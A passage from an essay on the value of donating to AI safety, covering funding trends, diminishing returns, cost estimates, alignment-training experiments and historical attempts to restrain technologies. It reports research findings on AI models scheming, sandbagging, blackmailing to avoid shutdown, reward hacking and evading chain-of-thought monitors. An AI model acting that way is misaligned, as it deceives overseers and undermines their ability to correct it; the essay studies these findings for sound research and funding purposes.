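| 10% of belief in the range; others spend $10 billion | 0.07% | $18,000 |

AI stays ahead of bednets if only one of these doubts is applied, but falls well behind if both are. Counting 10¹⁴ future people would divide every cost by 12,500, so applying both doubts matters much less to a donor who accepts that total.

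### How neglected AI safety still is

Wiblin put worldwide spending on AI safety at $9 million in 2017, up from $3 million in 2015, and estimated that fewer than 100 people worked on it. Hilton, who wrote 80,000 Hours' 2022 guide, estimated that spending had reached about $50 million in 2020. Greaves and MacAskill noted that Open Philanthropy was then spending under $30 million a year.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, including the $352 million it committed in August. Commitments can cover several years, so actual spending may rise more slowly.

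Other funders are growing too. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reports that the adviser Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. It also reports that Macroscopic Ventures plans to provide $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20–40 million. Not all of that money is for AI. Governments contribute smaller sums. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced in February 2026 that a fund for alignment research had over £27 million available, £5.6 million of it from OpenAI. The fund supports about 60 projects.

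The number of workers has grown more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the field had the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, while staff in policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500. Overall, that is growth of about 40% a year. Curves McAleese fitted to data going back to 2010 give much lower rates, 21% a year for technical staff and 30% for the others. Some of the difference may come from more thorough counting in 2025.

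Commenters on McAleese's post thought the total was too low. He counted only people at organisations he identified as working on AI safety, which left out many academics and several Chinese groups. One commenter said that his centre at Berkeley had about 18 technical staff, while McAleese listed ten. Other counts were too high. An employee of a Cambridge centre that McAleese had listed with 25 staff thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. The true number could easily be twice McAleese's estimate and still be small for a problem that might threaten everyone.

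Coefficient Giving's annual commitments to AI safety will have grown about sixfold over two years, while McAleese's staff count grew less than threefold over three years. This suggests the field is now short of people and projects more than money. Wiblin reported a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers for technical work as early as 2017. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives on problems "that no one owns". A funder that has to look for people to start projects may achieve less with an extra dollar than total funding would suggest.

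### What tenfold growth does to the next dollar

Under logarithmic returns, tenfold growth in spending makes the next dollar one-tenth as valuable, but returns can fall more slowly than this. A common family of curves makes the value of the next dollar proportional to R^(−η), where R is spending and a higher η means returns fall more steeply. Logarithmic returns have an η of 1, and the square-root pattern that Wagner-Döbler found in young fields has an η of 0.5. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an EA Forum post, reports that Open Philanthropy treated grantmaking as logarithmic by default but used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's recommended charities.

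| Growth in spending | Value of the next dollar, logarithmic | Square-root | η of 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1/10 | 1/3.2 | 1/2.4 |
| Twentyfold | 1/20 | 1/4.5 | 1/3.1 |
| Hundredfold | 1/100 | 1/10 | 1/5.6 |

Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 are at least 20 times what Hilton estimated for the whole field in 2020, and about 100 times what Wiblin estimated for 2017. So a donor who relies on an argument from 2017 may overstate the value of her money by a factor of 6 to 100, depending on how quickly returns diminish.

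All these curves assume that the available projects stay the same. In AI safety the projects have changed, because researchers can now run experiments on capable systems that did not exist in 2017. A larger field can also do things that a small one can't, such as testing each new system before its release. If new opportunities appear as quickly as funders use up the old ones, returns might not fall at all. Nobody has measured whether that has happened, so a donor has to judge from the specific projects that still lack money.

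Funding could soon grow much more. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimates the next funding wave at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two companies' stock-market listings. If all of it went to AI safety, logarithmic returns would make a dollar given afterwards worth about one-fortieth of a dollar given this year. The more a donor expects the listings to succeed, the more reason they therefore have to give now. The money would also come largely from the growth of the industry whose risks it is supposed to reduce, so it may be plentiful if AI companies race ahead but scarce if they struggle.

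Growth has been uneven within the field. Dickens estimates that efforts to get safety measures adopted receive less than 10% as much funding as research does. He also cites an estimate that governance researchers outnumber governance advocates by three to one. To set priorities, he uses the rough rule that cost-effectiveness is inversely proportional to the money already invested, which follows from logarithmic returns. He applies this rule to work on how AI will treat animals. If there is a 20% chance that even an aligned AI would be bad for animals, and this work receives much less than 20% as much money as AI safety, he thinks the next dollar does more good here than in AI safety.

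The rule also depends on the assumptions that the two problems are equally tractable and, in this case, that a bad outcome for animals is about as important as a catastrophe for humans. It is more reliable for finding gaps between similar kinds of work, such as research and advocacy on the same proposed law. Even then, there may be few advocates because campaigning too early or too clumsily can backfire. Dickens takes this risk seriously but thinks it is worth taking.

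### Published estimates and what goes into them

The simplest published estimate for AI is in Wiblin's guide. He put the risk of a serious catastrophe from AI within 100 years at 1% to 10%, and guessed that doubling the effort to prevent it would reduce the risk by around 1%. That is like assigning a 20% chance that the cost of solving alignment falls between $100 million and $100 trillion, and an 80% chance that alignment is either easy or impossible.

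Sadoff's student essay, *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, calls this 1% "negligible". But cutting a risk of 1% to 10% by 1% lowers the chance of catastrophe by between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, that saves 800,000 to 8 million lives in expectation. Doubling the effort in 2017 would have cost about $10 million a year. Even if donors had to pay that every year for 50 years, each life saved would cost only about $60 to $625. Sadoff's stronger objection is that 80,000 Hours gives no source for the 10% risk, and a price for preventing a hypothetical catastrophe can only be hypothetical too.

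The same rule gives a much higher price today. If the field spends $1 billion a year, a doubling costs an extra $1 billion instead of $10 million, and a 1% reduction in risk costs 100 times as much as in 2017. Greaves and MacAskill assumed the same price in 2021, when the field was far smaller. Hilton's 2022 guide for 80,000 Hours no longer gives a percentage. Hilton calls the problem "moderately tractable" and the judgement highly uncertain.

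The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built a narrower model in 2023 of programmes that bring people into the field, such as student courses and conference workshops. The model's inputs include the cost of a programme, the number of participants and how much more research they will do because of it. The output is years of research, weighted by quality, per million dollars. A funder can use this to choose between a course and a workshop. To compare either with bednets, she also needs an estimate of how much risk a year of research removes, which the model does not provide.

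Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, also from 2023, gives results for global health, animal welfare and existential risk in the same unit, healthy years. For a project on AI, the user enters the chance that it has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, and the size of the effect. This improves on the ignorance formula, in which more money can never reduce the chance of success, because it allows for harm. If a project that has an effect is 60% likely to reduce risk and 40% likely to increase it by the same amount, its expected benefit is four-fifths lower than if the effect were certain to be good. A 5% effect becomes 1%, and the sceptic's 0.5% becomes 0.1%.

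The newer Rethink Priorities model that Muñoz Morán presents estimates the value of a reduction in risk in more detail, but its users also have to supply the size of the reduction. So a donor can use these models to see which of her beliefs matter most, but not to check whether those beliefs are right. Two models may agree only because their users started from the same guess.

### Why willingness to pay is different

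Economists have also calculated how much society should be willing to pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner deciding for humanity. In their best scenario, AI can do all economically valuable work better than people and pursues human wellbeing, and the economy grows at 20% to 30% a year. In others, a misaligned AI takes over and humanity dies out, either at once or later. They calculate how much risk the planner would accept for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to remove the risk.

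Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would pay large sums even if extinction were unlikely, and might prefer not to develop such AI if the risk could not fall to zero. As in Aschenbrenner's model, this is because rich people gain little from extra consumption and have a lot to lose. The economist Charles Jones showed in 2024 that the planner may accept the gamble if there is no limit to how much better life can get as people grow richer. Growiec and Prettner find that even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk. They conclude that the world is investing far too little in AI safety.

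That conclusion needs a premise about what the money achieves. Willingness to pay measures how bad a danger is, so it is the same whether or not a programme works. At the US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life, $7 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $70,000 to each American, or about $24 trillion to the whole country. A $1 billion programme would therefore be worth its cost if it removed only about 0.004% of that risk. Even the sceptic who puts 10% probability on the middle range expects a programme to exceed this threshold more than a hundredfold. But a programme that achieves nothing, or that speeds up dangerous systems, fails to meet it however much people would pay to be safe.

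In a 2025 paper, Jones modeled how much to spend on reducing AI risk when the effectiveness of the spending is uncertain. He found that the best amount was well above 1% of US national income under a wide range of assumptions. One percent is roughly $300 billion a year, about 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. But Jones also assumed the range of effectiveness, and no one has any experience of what AI safety money could buy at that scale.

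## Experiments on whether safety work changes AI systems

The cost estimates for AI work assume that safety work has some effect. Researchers can check whether a technique at least changes how an AI system behaves in a test, usually by training the system further and comparing its behaviour before and after.

### Training systems not to deceive

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried to reduce scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written principles against deception before acting. On 26 evaluations that differed from the training examples, the rate of covert actions, such as lying to a user or deliberately doing badly on a task, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from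 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

The roughly thirtyfold drop is hard to interpret because the models often recognised that they were being tested. Their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, often mentioned a possible evaluation. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions the more aware they were. Part of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models suspected a test, and a scheming system would also behave well in that situation. The training also only partly stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had given it.

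Anthropic reported in 2025 that models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, attributes this behaviour in Claude 4 mainly to a gap in its safety training. That training was almost entirely chat, but in the dilemmas the model could use software tools. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of extra examples and measured how often it then misbehaved in three dilemmas. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

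| Extra training examples | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI behaves well in dilemmas like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| AI also explains the values behind its choice | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples that resembled the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training on the advice examples, which looked much less like the test, improved both results with far less data.

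The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5's own score is weak evidence, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios similar to the test. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and that model almost never blackmailed but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models.

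### Fixes found by automated researchers

AI systems can now do some of this research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's rules
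- obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes
- power seeking
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five automated researchers read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. They received scores on three to five public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

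The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had not seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and in most cases to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the automated researchers worked with only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, to propose fixes for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours per idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while the humans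 closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans could not see their results and try again. The winning automated score is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so it is probably too high, for the reason Smith and Winkler give. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have done better than the 28 humans. The claim covers only failures that somebody already knows how to measure, so it is narrower than the title of the accompanying blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, suggests.

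In another trial, which used a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training examples for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The early version's alignment score rose to 65%, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The best set had only about 2,400 examples. But the score covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so it does not show that such a small set could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment work.

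### Fixes that fail elsewhere

Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes would survive extensive later training on other tasks. Developers normally continue to train a model by rewarding successful results, and a badly designed task can accidentally reward cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied this problem with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). They taught it a short constitution that included rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation, then rewarded it for breaking those rules.

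One experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests written in a particular style. Halfway through, the models that had learned the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model given the same rewards. By the end, the two rates were about the same. Adding rewards for following the constitution on some other prompts slowed the change, but the harmful rate still reached 65%. Written reasoning that the rules didn't apply preceded 92% of the harmful answers from models that had learned the constitution, compared with 34% of those from the original model. In a second experiment, models that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat on coding tasks, though they cheated less than the original model on short written tasks unlike those in the training. Khursheed and colleagues tested only this one small model, so a more capable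 one might retain its constitution better or worse.

According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models which learn to exploit flawed scoring can become misaligned in other ways. A one-line change in how the training described that behaviour cut the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, while standard safety training left up to 70% of it in place.

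But success on one model doesn't guarantee success on a larger one. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a method for reducing misalignment that its developers tuned for a model with 120 billion parameters, where it worked. It worked less well on a 550-billion-parameter model from the same family, reducing misalignment in unfamiliar situations but not noticeably in situations that resembled the training. It was also unreliable at 30 billion parameters, so size alone does not explain the difference. Developers may have to retune such a method for every new model, which is difficult for outside researchers who cannot train the largest ones.

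OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model at the time, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But Astra is harder to monitor, because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to reveal wrongdoing there. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

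OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors. However, the decline in monitorability makes the drop in flags harder to interpret. If the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the drop could reflect worse detection. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile."

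### Do safety scores simply rise with capability?

A better safety score may mean only that the model has become more capable. If so, companies would produce the improvement anyway, and a donor who paid for it would add nothing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check this in *Safetywashing*. They calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark results that captures the most variation among the models (about 70%). They then checked whether each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score.

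Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates similarly with capability adds little information. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. They found that tests of moral knowledge and factual accuracy mostly measured capability, while some tests of behaviour did not. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable. In the table, which includes two later studies, a positive figure means that more capable models got better safety scores.

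| Safety test | Study | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral norms | Ren and colleagues | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | Ren and colleagues | 0.81 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | Ren and colleagues | −0.67 |
| Avoiding unsafe actions | *PropensityBench* | 0.10 |
| Avoiding blackmail or leaks, 21 models | Wang and colleagues | −0.44 |
| The same, 40 models | Wang and colleagues | −0.16 |
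| Resisting jailbreaks, 21 models | Wang and colleagues | 0.08 |
| The same, 41 models | Wang and colleagues | 0.34 |

Both later studies suggest that safe behaviour does not reliably come with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared safety with users' ratings of models and found almost no relationship. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues measured capability with two tests of academic knowledge. This measure correlated with success at customer-service tasks (0.60) but not consistently with safety. Their figures changed considerably as they added models, and they describe the analysis as exploratory.

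A low correlation can also mean that a benchmark measures safety badly. Wang and colleagues found that answering "unsafe" every time would beat five of 21 models on a benchmark that asks them to judge whether records of AI behaviour are unsafe. Another benchmark counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. Of the 18 models tested on it, Llama-3.1-8B was rated safest, and it had the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science.

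*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem across 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. This matters for the automated researchers because their success is measured by higher scores on such benchmarks. Chen and colleagues reduced the danger by using several benchmarks for each failure and keeping one hidden.

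### What companies would do without donors

Companies have commercial reasons to fix failures that customers notice, such as false claims and blackmail. Anthropic found Claude 4's misbehaviour in its own assessment during training, and its staff developed the new training. A donor who had paid for the same work would probably have changed little. As automated research makes fixes cheaper, companies become more likely to make them unprompted.

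The incentive is weaker when a safety property mainly protects against future dangers. OpenAI describes readable reasoning as a core goal of its research, yet it released Astra after finding that monitorability had declined. In response, it monitored all of Astra's external tool use for misalignment, which took significant computing power. Companies therefore still do such work under commercial pressure, but they may do too little of it or release a system before the work is finished.

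Differences between companies also suggest that safety depends on their choices. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety by developer. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in rankings on blackmail and leaks, and more than half on jailbreaks. The sample included only a few models from each developer, and the analysis can't show what caused the differences. But if the least careful companies are slow to use known methods, persuading them could achieve more than inventing another method, and Dickens estimates that such persuasion gets much less funding than research.

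Companies do use some outside work. Schoen and colleagues' experiment combined Apollo's testing with OpenAI's access to its own models. Chen and colleagues, whose project was part of an Anthropic fellowship, used public benchmarks such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks in their experiments on other developers' open models. Both benchmarks' lead authors also worked on *Safetywashing*, mostly a project of the Center for AI Safety. Outside benchmarks therefore helped direct the open-model experiments, but not the trial on Claude Opus 4.8, which used simulated conversations.

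Developers can also adopt a safety benchmark but use it poorly. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes questions whose answers are clear from the context, for comparison with its ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results on the clear questions as evidence of safety, because those questions mostly measure capability. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias result reported in commercial model releases, although it correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A donor who funds a benchmark may also need to fund help with using it.

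### What automation does to the value of human work

Automated research is already cheap. Chen and colleagues estimate that one automated researcher costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid a human. At those rates, five automated researchers working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, while one human working for eight hours costs $1,200. The $130 excludes the computers used for training and the human work to build the system and choose its benchmarks.

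If these results hold up, paying people to propose fixes for well-measured failures will soon be poor value. Automated researchers that started from a human suggestion did no better than those that chose their own direction. A fix that a person finds this year may come only a few months before a machine would have found it.

Work on what to measure may become more valuable. A good new benchmark can now lead quickly to many candidate fixes, but automated researchers have nothing to optimise until someone notices the failure. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, machines search for promising methods, and people refine the results. The relative value of donations and careers may change too. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. If money can buy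 automated research, this shortage of people will limit the value of donations less than it does now.

The benefits may not extend to research that is hard to check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that automated work could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers might then deploy a dangerous system because they wrongly believed they had aligned it. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, lists four reasons why this problem is likely to be worse than with human research:

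- Training AI researchers to satisfy reviewers leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch.
- AI systems make mistakes that do not resemble human ones.
- Their solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot evaluate.
- Systems with the same training may all make the same mistake.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives a mild example of the difficulty. A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods they reported came from those 39. But the automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined system might manipulate the results. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* offers a more hopeful view, that automation can help with its own supervision. It suggests using AI for experiments whose results people can check, including experiments on how to supervise harder research and detect scheming.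 That gives donors a reason to fund human work on supervision before companies begin to rely on automated research that nobody can check.

### From known failures to catastrophe

A system that tried to take power would probably deceive people, seek resources and resist correction, so tests of those behaviours have some bearing on catastrophic risk. It is encouraging that training can reduce these behaviours at all, especially when the improvement extends to situations the training did not include. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible has to explain why these early successes will not continue.

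They might not continue, because the most dangerous failures may not appear in current systems. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to attract attention. Others may emerge only after a model has worked independently for days, whereas each method in the experiment trained a model for about 30 minutes. Even a low failure rate may be too high if one failure is enough to cause a disaster. At o3's rate of 0.4%, a million similar opportunities would produce 4,000 covert actions, though ordinary use may prompt such actions less often than tests designed to provoke them.

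A donor can put invented figures on these doubts. Suppose that a $100 million programme removes nine-tenths of a measured failure, and that half of all AI catastrophes would require this failure. Suppose also that the fix has a 5% chance of working on systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 5% chance that no company would otherwise have found it in time. The programme would then avert 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.11%, of catastrophes. That is close to Greaves and MacAskill's rate of 1% per $1 billion.

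If the fix has only a 0.5% chance of working on such systems, the programme is a tenth as effective. Experiments can establish the nine-tenths figure, and tests on successive generations of models can improve the estimate of whether a fix will last. They cannot show how many catastrophes would involve the failure, and they provide only indirect evidence about what companies would have done without the donor's money.

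## What the history of other technologies shows

Past attempts to stop, slow or redirect new technologies are the nearest thing to a track record for attempts to steer AI. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) conclude from that record that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and that campaigners can change only the dates. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with a job advertisement. But their evidence is mostly historical, so anyone can check it.

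### The case that steering fails

Each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues argue that once the preconditions exist, the invention soon follows, no matter who makes it. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Societies have also developed along similar lines without contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, tax officials and professional armies.

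Competition then spreads useful technologies, because states and companies that refuse them lose ground to those that adopt them. This limits what any of them can choose. Scholars of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than the reverse, call one version of this idea military–economic adaptationism. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption, because they fear attack or coercion by better-equipped rivals.

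Public pressure does seem to have held back some technologies, and Barnett and colleagues explain most of these cases by the availability of substitutes. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century failed because smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition, but its restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread online. Barnett and colleagues conclude from such cases that humanity cannot forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, and they think AI is such a technology.

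Even if the rule is right, the dates matter. Suppose the risk that AI kills everyone is 10%, and an extra year of preparation would remove a fiftieth of that risk. A one-year delay would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points and save 16 million of the 8 billion people alive, in expectation. Barnett and colleagues would object that delay also postpones the cures they expect from AI. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would prevent more than about a quarter of those deaths as soon as it arrived, the delay would cause more deaths among people alive today than it prevented. Anyone who also counts 10¹⁴ future people would still favour the delay by a huge margin.

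The rule also predicts little about the details of a technology, which can decide who benefits from it. The Aztecs had grids and tax officials but no ocean-going ships or guns, and those differences helped the Spanish conquer them. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay by another determinist, rejects the optimistic conclusion of Barnett and colleagues on similar grounds. It argues that if governments no longer need their citizens' labour, the citizens' welfare depends on the kindness of rulers or on whatever power people without economic value still have. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that it is possible to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach called differential technology development. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at coordinating.

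Simultaneous discovery weakens the case for funding technical safety research, because it suggests that somebody else would soon have found the same methods without the donors' money. It also supports the claim by Anthropic's defenders that others would have built equally capable systems anyway.

### Ozone, germs, clones and bombs

The clearest success is the removal of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every UN member eventually joined. The world has since phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals controlled by the treaty. Rich countries have given poorer ones more than $3 billion to help them switch.

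CFCs fit the rule about substitutes, but companies still had to develop them. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986. The prospect of a treaty gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, which made the treaty affordable. It also helped that CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue.

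Verification was unusually easy because CFCs stay in the air for decades and scientists anywhere can measure them. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

Biological weapons show what can happen without verification. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a treaty that bans their development and possession took effect in 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. Governments later negotiated a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the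 draft in 2001.

The treaty may still have discouraged other countries, and no state has openly built a biological arsenal since. But giving up biological weapons was a small sacrifice, because germs act slowly and can infect the side that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet violation is therefore worrying for AI, since a government took great trouble to cheat for a weapon of doubtful value.

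Barnett and colleagues find human cloning the hardest case to explain. Scottish researchers cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996. Many countries then outlawed human cloning, and no birth of a human clone has been confirmed in the three decades since. Barnett and colleagues answer that cloning would take many decades to give a country any competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. Technical difficulty may also partly explain the absence of human clones, since nobody cloned monkeys by Dolly's method until 2018.

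Not everyone has obeyed the ban on editing the genes of embryos that will become children. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, who had already been born. A court sent him to prison for three years. His punishment probably deterred others, but the authorities learned of the births because the story became public, and a more discreet clinic might escape notice. Forgoing embryo editing has so far been a small sacrifice, because most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead.

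Nuclear weapons have the military value that biological weapons and cloning lack. AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Inspectors check civilian nuclear sites under a treaty in force since 1970, though Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until 1991, and North Korea left the treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006. Many of the countries that held back had less need for a bomb because a powerful ally protected them.

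Opponents of nuclear power sometimes stopped something more valuable than they realised. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on the group's case studies, reports that Italy banned nuclear power and that safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build. It estimates that such restrictions lose some countries up to tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year, partly because of air pollution from coal. Restraint also reinforced itself, because with fewer plants under construction, engineers learned less about building them cheaply and nuclear power stayed uncompetitive.

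The Chernobyl disaster justified demands for better reactors, but much of the public turned against nuclear power altogether. After an AI accident, safety campaigners could similarly have more influence than they expected but less control over how people use it.

### How AI compares

AI differs from these technologies in several ways that matter for restraint:

| Technology | Commercial value | Actors | Visibility of violations | Military use |
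|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Modest, with substitutes | A few large producers | High | Very little |
| Biological weapons | None | A few state programmes | Very low | Limited |
| Cloning and embryo editing | Small so far | Many laboratories and clinics | Low | None soon |
| Nuclear weapons | None | A few dozen states at most | Fairly high | Very high |
| Nuclear power | High | Governments and energy companies | Very high | Indirect |
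| Advanced AI | Very high | A few leaders, many followers | Data centres high, their use low | High and broad |

AI differs from these technologies most in its commercial value. According to AI Impacts, the main reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation is that the value was hard to capture. Nuclear power, for instance, saves lives through cleaner air, but nobody pays the operator for that. AI companies can charge their customers directly. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay adds that restraint was easier when a technology took years to develop and earned nothing along the way, or when a single institution controlled it. Those conditions are absent or weaker for AI.

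The military comparison is also unfavourable to restraining AI. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, write that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer, rather than single weapons, have arguably had the most profound military effects. No country has ever given up electricity. A treaty can limit warheads by counting them, but AI is harder to limit this way because an army can use the same system to plan supplies, write software and choose targets. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a set of six brief case studies, nonetheless calls general-purpose technologies a flawed reference class for restraining AI. That seems right for narrower proposals, because governments that would never give up chemistry have agreed to ban nerve gas, and they might similarly restrict the most dangerous AI systems and allow the rest.

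AI does have the advantage that only a few companies can build the most capable systems, in data centres too large to hide. But inspectors would need to know what the computers are doing, and AI Impacts notes that a centre training a new AI system may look much like one updating a search engine. Control may also have to be stricter than it was for other technologies. Stopping half of all nuclear plants removes about half the danger, whereas one sufficiently powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. In that case, the degree of control achieved over nuclear power or biological weapons would not be enough.

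### Which cases get remembered

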